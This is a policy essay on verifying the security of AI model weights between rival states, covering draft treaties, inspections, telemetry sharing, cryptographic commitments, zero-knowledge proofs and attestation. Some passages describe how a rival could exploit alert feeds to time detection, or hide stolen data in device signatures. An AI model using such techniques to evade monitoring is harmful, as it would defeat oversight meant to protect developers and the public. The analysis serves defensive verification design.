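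MIRI warns that a well-resourced attacker could extract the private key from a current chip and use it to fake the chip's location. Hardware attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about which software it is running, has the same weakness, because anyone who holds the key can sign a false statement.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) turned MIRI's ideas into a draft treaty. A council led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. Investigators could use short-notice "challenge" inspections to look for hidden chips. These ongoing checks would cover chip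 use and research, but not security. If the treaty gave them the task, inspectors who were beside the machines every day could also notice an unlocked door or an unapproved cable. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

### US-China talks in late 2026

The United States and China have started to talk about AI but have not announced any inspections. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, they set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both governments, except that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

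On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

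Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said afterwards that both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. On the same day he said he opposed strong regulation of AI. Three days earlier, his government had announced tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips. Another meeting is expected at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

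The incident channel could supply a piece of one of the seven parts, a place to discuss alarms. It depends on each side choosing to report. A government that learned of a theft by a criminal group might use the channel, because the other side would also be at risk. If it suspected the other side's own spies, it would probably keep quiet and watch them. The public statements don't indicate whether the theft of weights counts as a serious incident.

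### Permanent monitoring, surprise visits or national assurance

If the two states did go further, they could choose permanent monitoring, with sensors and perhaps inspectors at every declared site. No other method is fast enough to catch a lapse before someone can copy the weights. But each state would then have its rival's equipment beside some of its most valuable networks. The equipment could reveal when traffic peaks and when the defences are down for maintenance, and a hidden flaw in it could let an attacker in.

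Supporters can answer that the monitor only needs to count data, that the link to it can be one-way, and that both sides can take apart identical units. The Soviet Union accepted foreign inspectors at the gate of its Votkinsk missile factory on similar terms. This answer works for a traffic counter but is weaker for the rest of a security standard, because the inspectors would be checking the defences themselves, whereas those at Votkinsk were checking missiles.

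Frequent short-notice inspections would leave less foreign equipment behind and could begin with existing methods, but they are slow. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state gets at least 12 hours' notice of a challenge inspection and can then take up to 108 hours after the team lands to give it access. In those five days, a thief with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy two terabytes 27 times.

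Inspectors could still examine what a developer can't rebuild in five days, such as whether the network holding the model weights is physically separate, or whether two supposedly independent layers share an administrator. They could also read months of logs if the developer could not alter them. Visits would therefore deter lasting neglect but miss most short lapses. A quota of routine visits would probably work better than a right to demand a visit after an accusation. No state used the Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections in the treaty's first 25 years, partly because demanding one amounts to publicly accusing another state of cheating.

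Under the third approach, national assurance with limited foreign checks, each government would continuously monitor its own developers, and the other government would check only how well it did so. Nuclear safeguards already rest partly on national records, which the IAEA verifies. Brazil and Argentina, former nuclear rivals, have gone further since 1991 through a joint agency that sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants.

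The national inspectors work for the government most likely to lie, but that government also wants to keep its weights from being stolen, so it has more reason to inspect honestly than a state hiding missiles would. The foreign side could check the inspectors' findings by picking a site and a week at random and having them start sending a dummy file out of the network. It would learn only whether the developer stopped the transfer in time. The government could still warn the developer beforehand, so the foreign side would need an observer present from the moment it named the site.

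National assurance is the most realistic of the three for the next few years because it needs the least foreign access and does not depend on hardware that is not yet fully designed. Its weak point is that a government might hide a break-in to avoid embarrassment, and probably only whistleblowers or foreign intelligence would reveal it. National assurance also needs national inspectors with real powers. The United States has no such inspectors for model weights, and creating them would require the act of Congress that Mitch and colleagues described.

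## Whether security telemetry could be shared with a rival

Under national assurance, foreign inspectors would visit occasionally and see nothing between visits. Security telemetry, the constant stream of logs, scan results, configuration states and alerts that a developer's systems already produce, could fill those gaps. A government that received it could follow a rival developer's security from day to day, but its intelligence service could also use it to plan a break-in.

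### What each kind of data gives away

| Data | What a verifier could check | What an attacker could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Asset lists (machines, software versions, locations) | Whether the other checks cover every system | Where the weights are, and which known flaws to try |
| Unpatched flaws | Whether repairs meet the agreed deadlines | Which ways in are open, and for how long |
| Access logs | Whether two people approved each access to the weights | Whose login to steal, and at what hour its use looks normal |
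| Network flows (how much data moved between which machines, and when) | Whether enough data left to contain a copy of the weights | The network's layout, and how much a thief could hide in normal traffic |
| Alerts | Whether the monitoring works and staff respond to it | Which methods the monitoring detects, and how fast |
| Incident reports | Whether the developer admits and repairs its failures | Which attacks succeeded, and how long they went unnoticed |

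Sharing a live feed of security alerts with a rival is risky even when the feed is quiet, because the rival can learn which of its methods go undetected. Suppose it tries one at noon from a rented server in a third country, then watches the feed. An alert at 12:40 shows that detection took 40 minutes. If no alert ever appears, the method probably works. A spy already inside the network could also use the feed, carrying on while it stays quiet and erasing the traces and leaving at the first relevant alert.

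Sharing only weekly totals would only partly hide what the detection rule catches. The rule in the earlier example raised about 625 false alarms a year, or 12 a week, give or take three or four, so one extra alarm would not be noticeable. But a rival could try the same method 20 times in a week, and the total would rise to about 32 if the rule caught it and stay near 12 if it didn't.

### FedRAMP's limits on disclosure

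Even a friendly government doesn't ask for all of a provider's security data. FedRAMP's regular reports leave out details that would help an attacker. Providers identify each flaw by a tracking number they assign, and they don't have to name the affected machine or software. They do have to report whether attackers could reach and exploit the flaw, and when the provider expects to lower its rating. FedRAMP can demand the sensitive details during a review or an investigation. In a May 2026 preview of its rules, FedRAMP also told agencies not to request extra information unless the agency's head or a delegate found a demonstrable need, and to notify FedRAMP of any such request.

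A rival could still use this reduced format. An intelligence service that read an entry for a flaw that is reachable from the internet, probably exploitable and due for repair on April 13 would know that the flaw was worth searching for and that it had to find it before then. Federal agencies receive such entries because they need them to protect their own files and because they have no reason to attack the provider.

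### Ways to share less

The two states could reduce what they share in several ways, from simply waiting to building a special computer.

| Method | What goes in | What the other state gets | What still leaks | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Full records | The same records, weeks or years later | Anything that is still true by then | In use for decades |
| Aggregation | Many records | Totals or averages | Trends, and sometimes single entries | In wide use |
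| Pass or fail | Measurements and a fixed rule | One yes or no per period | The date of each failure | Simple, but only as credible as whoever answers |
| Sealed commitments | Full records, which the developer keeps | A short code for each record, and later a few records | The number and timing of records, and whatever the developer opens | Standard cryptography, but only proposals for AI data centres |
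| Zero-knowledge proofs | Full records, which the developer keeps | A proof that the records satisfy a rule | That they satisfied it, and when | Research on network logs |
| Jointly inspected computer | Raw logs | An agreed verdict | The verdict, and anything that escapes the machine | Proposed for AI, with nuclear prototypes |

Delaying disclosure works for facts that go out of date. A password that the developer changed in May is useless in August, but a network's layout can stay the same for years. For flaws, the delay should start at the repair, because FedRAMP's targets allow up to 192 days to repair some flaws, and providers can choose to leave others unrepaired indefinitely. Delay also makes the data less useful to the verifying state. A record that arrives three months after someone copied the weights can help assign blame but is too late to prevent the copying.

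Overlapping totals can reveal more than the developer intends. If a developer reports 14 unpatched servers across four sites, and a separate report lists 3 in total across three of those sites, the fourth site must have 11. Statisticians often add random noise to totals to prevent such inferences. But a verifier checking the security of model weights may be looking for a single unexplained access, which the noise would hide.

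A yes-or-no answer reveals little if the question is fixed. If the verifying state can choose the question, it can ask whether traffic was below 50 gigabytes, then 25, then 37, and ten such answers narrow the figure to about a thousandth of the original range. A "no" is also most useful to an attacker on the day it arrives, because a defence may still be down. The agreement could let the developer repair the fault before answering, but the verifying state would then learn of the lapse later.

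Sealed commitments rely on a hash function, which turns any file into a short code. In practice, nobody can work out the file from the code or find a second file with the same code. The developer sends the codes immediately and keeps the records. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a proposal for verifying how data centres use AI chips, the verifier later picks records at random. The developer must then enter those records into a secure system that discloses only what both sides have agreed to disclose.

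The developer must commit to its logs before learning which ones the verifier wants, so that it can't rewrite them afterward. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a similar protocol for certifying AI models, in which the developer commits to a model before the auditor draws the test questions, and so can't adapt the model to the test. But the verifier opens only a sample of the logs, so a single false record will usually go undetected, as a short lapse does in an ordinary audit.

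A zero-knowledge proof can cover every record, so it avoids sampling. It proves mathematically that hidden data satisfy a rule and reveals nothing else about the data. *Towards Verifiable Network Telemetry without Special Purpose Hardware* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) applies such proofs to records in NetFlow, a common format for routers' traffic summaries. Earlier systems needed secure areas inside special processors, which were complex to deploy and hard to scale. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes evaluating the evidence on computers with no network connection, with zero-knowledge proofs as a second choice if they mature.

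That first choice resembles the "trusted clusters" that Baker and colleagues described. The verifying state supplies and secures the chips so that it can trust the result. The inspected state controls the surrounding room, including the cables, radio signals and anything people carry out, and can therefore limit what leaves. Such a computer could answer questions that no simple rule covers, such as whether an alarm at three in the morning had an innocent cause. A human expert who read the logs would remember them. Baker and colleagues suggested using AI agents instead and wiping their memory, but the agents that helped METR read OpenAI's transcripts in 2026 were often unreliable.

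Between 1996 and 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a simpler version of this problem. They developed equipment to check plutonium from dismantled weapons without revealing how the weapons worked. A detector took classified measurements inside a closed system, which then lit a green or red lamp. The three parties demonstrated prototypes but never used them in regular inspections.

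### A weekly limit on outgoing data

Suppose a developer keeps its weights in an enclave, a closed part of the network with one outgoing cable. The two states want a weekly statement that the data leaving it stayed under a set limit. They first have to choose the limit. A limit of one megabyte per second would allow 605 gigabytes to leave in a week, more than the 500 gigabytes of the compressed model in the earlier example, so compliance would not show that the model was still inside.

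They settle on a limit of 50 gigabytes a week. Ordinary traffic, such as status messages and logs, takes up about 20. A thief who used only the remaining 30 would need almost 17 weeks to remove the compressed model, slightly less than the median of 122 days that spies went undetected in Mandiant's cases. A limit of 25 gigabytes would lengthen the theft to 100 weeks, but it would also reveal more to the rival about ordinary traffic and cause more false alarms.

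A counter on the cable records how much data leaves each hour. The system combines each figure with a long random number, hashes the result and sends the hash abroad within the hour. Sending a week's 168 hourly figures themselves would show when staff work, when backups run and when the network is down for maintenance. Without the random number, a rival that knew the counter rounded to the nearest megabyte could hash every figure from 0 to 50,000 in under a second and see which one matched.

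On Sunday night the developer adds up the hidden figures and gets 21 gigabytes. It produces a zero-knowledge proof that the figures match the 168 codes, that none is negative, and that they total less than 50 gigabytes. Ruling out negative figures prevents the developer from offsetting an hour of 500 gigabytes with a false entry of minus 490. The other state checks the proof against the codes it has received all week. It learns that the total was under the limit, but not that it was 21 gigabytes or when the data left.

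If both states fully trusted the counter, it could add up the week's figures itself and send a signed yes or no. The codes would still be useful because they prevent the developer from changing the hourly record later. If a dispute about a night in January arises in March, the developer can open that night's original figures inside the jointly inspected computer.

The weekly statement would arrive too late to stop a fast theft. Without a physical cap on the cable, a thief with a one-gigabit connection could take the compressed model in about an hour on Monday, and the other state would not find out until Sunday. The developer also has to move weights out for legitimate reasons, such as loading a new model onto the servers that answer customers. The agreement would need an exception for such transfers, and announcing a transfer would reveal to a rival that a release was near.

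### A valid proof about a false log

The proof shows that 168 recorded numbers add up to less than 50 gigabytes, but not that the numbers are real or that there is only one cable. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which presents a prototype for signed audit records, acknowledges a similar limit. A signature proves that a trusted key signed a statement, but not that the software behind the statement ran correctly. Numbering the records doesn't reveal an event that never entered the log, because the missing event leaves no gap in the sequence.

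*Policy-Compliant Cloud Storage Systems* (2026) uses a formal model to prove that a validated log from a trusted monitor is missing no entries. This would make it hard for a developer to delete the record of a single embarrassing access. But the log covers only accesses that pass through the monitor, so it would miss any use of a forgotten copy of the weights on another server.

The two states would therefore have to trust the sensor and its position as well as the mathematics. One option is optical taps, which copy the traffic on a fibre without interrupting it. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) estimates the upfront cost of tapping traffic inside a data centre at 0.2% to 1.5% of the centre's total cost, or $20 million to $150 million for a $10 billion site. The taps would probably have to record random samples because the volume of traffic is so large.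 An enclave needs taps only on the few cables that cross its boundary, which should be much cheaper.

In *Network Traffic Hashing*, Amodo suggested that the verifying state control the hashing device and give it a secret key. Only that device could then produce a valid code, so the developer could not invent readings. The developer could still try to send real traffic around the device, so inspectors would have to trace its cables, check the walls for other cables, and have someone send a dummy file to see whether the count rises. These measures would not detect an employee carrying data out on a drive.

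### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation could show that the sensor runs the software both sides approved. When the device starts, a protected part of its chip hashes the software and signs the result with a key the manufacturer built in. The verifying state compares the hash with that of the approved version. A match shows that the approved software started on a chip that holds the key, but not that the software is free of mistakes.

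Security chips have a poor record. Baker and colleagues cited a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security chip that had a high security certification. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in Intel and AMD technologies that protect data during processing or anchor a machine's security. Flaws in the hardware itself usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Baker and colleagues' figures imply that replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $120 billion, whereas replacing a few hundred simple sensors would be affordable.

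China and the United States would each have reason to doubt an attestation key from a manufacturer in the other country. Attesting the developer's own servers would also reveal the exact versions of their software, much as an asset list would. Attesting only the sensor would be safer, because both states already know its design.

Britain's experience with the Chinese equipment maker Huawei shows how hard it is to verify that a machine in use matches the design that was inspected. From 2010, security-cleared staff at a centre in England examined the source code of Huawei equipment in British telephone networks. In 2018 the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance, partly because the centre could not confirm that the code it had inspected matched the software in the networks.

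### Equipment that could spy

A sensor that reports to a rival could also leak information it shouldn't. In 1978 the United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Devices would send messages with digital signatures that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, realised that a device could hide information in the signatures. Ten hidden bits would be enough to identify one silo in 1,000.

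Amodo's secret key raises the same concern. A valid code looks like random characters, and the developer can't check it without the key, so the device could send stolen data in its place. At 32 bytes an hour, it could send about 280 kilobytes a year. Stealing the weights that way would take more than a million years, but in one year the device could send more than 20,000 passwords of 12 characters each. The verifying state could reveal each week's key at the end of the week, so that the developer could recompute the codes and detect any hidden message, but only after it had been sent.

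Baker and colleagues recommended taking apart a random sample of devices. They also recommended that both states use the same simple, open design and scan every device. The inspected state would physically limit how much data the devices could send. Keeping the devices off the internet would also make it hard for the verifying state to send all of them a command to sabotage the site.

A rival could also secretly insert "verification backdoors" that let it appear to comply while cheating, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025). The paper suggests developing the verification equipment in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. It also points to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries fly over one another's territory with certified sensors of limited resolution. The country being observed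 can inspect the aircraft first or provide its own. For a weight enclave, the equivalent would be a counter that is physically unable to read the data it counts.

### When the cryptography fails

The signatures, sealed codes and proofs all depend on mathematical problems that nobody should be able to solve in a reasonable time. Two events in 2026 showed that AI can make that assumption less safe. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. One researcher and the company's Claude Mythos Preview model found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

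The HAWK attack effectively halved the scheme's key strength. For the smallest key size, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK, so no real system was at risk. If a treaty's sensors had signed their readings with small HAWK keys, anyone who recovered a key could have forged the readings.

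In the second case, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5, 2026, that while testing unreleased models, both had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and have always existed. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the government's post-quantum standards, the approved cryptography for resisting quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to these standards by mid-2027. They have not published their methods.

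They did tell the US government, which makes the case awkward for any treaty. For some time, American officials knew about weaknesses that the rest of the world did not, so a Chinese ministry that had agreed to rely on the affected methods would have been trusting cryptography that its rival knew to be weak. The companies haven't named the methods. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to count anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, two very common families, among them. Some of the most compact zero-knowledge proofs use elliptic curves.

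No commitment scheme can both hide its contents from an opponent with unlimited computing power and stop a developer with the same power from changing them, so the design of a sealed code determines which protection is weaker. If secrecy is weaker, a rival that stored ten years of codes could one day read the logs behind them. Tsai's post quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of decrypting it later. If protection against changes is weaker, old logs stay secret, but a developer might rewrite any it has not yet opened. States should generally prefer the second weakness for defence data, because a record needs protection from changes only until the dispute about it is over, while secrecy may matter for decades.

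The equipment would also need a way to change its cryptography. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported that researchers expect attacks to improve and argued that the ability to switch methods had become the real measure of readiness. An ordinary company can switch with a software update. But someone could hide something harmful in an update to a sealed device that two rivals have already inspected, so both would have to inspect the new software before installing it.

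### What the superpowers shared about missile tests

The United States and Russia exchanged telemetry from missile tests for years. During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as acceleration and fuel pressure to its makers. Each side used ships, aircraft and ground stations to listen to the other's signals. The START treaty, in force from 1994 to 2009, required each side to broadcast all of these data and, with narrow exceptions, banned encrypting or jamming them. Each side also gave the other recordings of its tests about two months after they took place, with the information needed to interpret them. This helped both sides check how much weight a missile could carry and how many warheads it released.

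New START, which took effect in 2011, was looser. It did not limit how much weight missiles could carry, so neither side needed telemetry to check compliance, and they exchanged some mainly to build confidence. Each country shared telemetry from no more than five of its launches a year, chose which ones, and could encrypt the rest. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States stopped providing telemetry that June. The treaty expired in February 2026.

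The START exchanges show that rivals can share sensitive technical data for years, and that sharing can end within months when relations worsen. But missile flight-test data are much safer to share than data about live defences. A country chooses when to test a missile and can prepare what it broadcasts. The data also give a rival little help in disabling the missile, whereas a spy can directly exploit the knowledge that a particular server lacks a patch.

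Delayed sharing also works better for missile telemetry because a missile's design changes slowly. A two-month-old recording is still good evidence about the design, while a network log of the same age is little evidence of whether the weights are safe today. Each side could also check the recordings against its own radar and receiver data, whereas a foreign government usually has no independent record of a developer's traffic unless it has already broken in.

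### Sharing with allies

Allies share more, but even they mostly exchange information about attackers, such as the addresses and malicious software that a group uses. This helps each country defend itself and reveals little about the sender's weaknesses. Some go further and let foreign specialists see live systems in return for help. Since 2018, the US military's Cyber Command has sent teams, at the host's invitation, to search partner countries' networks for intruders.

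Allies also tell each other about flaws before the public learns of them. After the NSA's warning in December 2026, British cybersecurity officials confirmed that an undisclosed discovery affected cryptography in current use, according to a news report that Tsai quotes. The news report does not show how the officials learned of the discovery or how much detail they had.

An American developer could probably let British or Japanese inspectors read access logs and recent incident reports at its own offices. If the inspectors misused what they saw, their governments would risk an alliance worth far more than one model. But trust between allies has limits. In 2013, German media reported that the NSA had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. Sharing the logs also creates more copies to steal. If five governments hold the same logs and each has a 2% chance a year of losing them to a spy,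 the chance that at least one loses them in a given year is almost 10%.

Allies could test the equipment before rivals have to rely on it. Two friendly states could install counters on each other's enclaves, try to cheat, and publish what they found about the devices. If the trial failed, the allies would lose some money and be embarrassed, while the same failure between the United States and China could expose a developer's defences.

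### What rivals could share, and when

The United States and China could already exchange some security information. If a criminal group stole a model, the developer's government could share the group's network addresses and methods once the developer had locked the group out. Both governments would have a reason to stop the group, and the notice would reveal little about the developer's remaining defences. The two countries could also work on common standards for protecting model weights. Bucknall and colleagues thought this possible as long as each developer's specific measures stayed confidential. They noted that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Yearly statistics, such as the median time to repair a serious flaw, would also be fairly safe to share after a delay, but the other side could not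 check them.

The weekly limit on outgoing data is the best candidate for sharing later. It measures something close to theft, needs a simple sensor on a few cables, and usually reveals only one "yes" a week. The developer might next prove, without disclosing names, that its access logs show two different people approving every access. That would be harder to trust because the developer's own software produces the logs, and the proof would still pass if the second person approved every request without reading it. Alerts should stay inside the jointly inspected computer. Once a year, that computer might report whether the developer's staff had responded within an hour to each test that observers started, which would show that the monitoring worked without showing a rival what else it could detect.

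A state should never share live alerts or current lists of unpatched flaws with a rival, even in summary. They would give the verifying state some reassurance, but its spies could use them to break in. Complete asset lists should also stay private, although the two states must declare enough to show which buildings should have counters. They could declare the address of each site that holds weights and the number of cables leaving it, but withhold server names and software versions.
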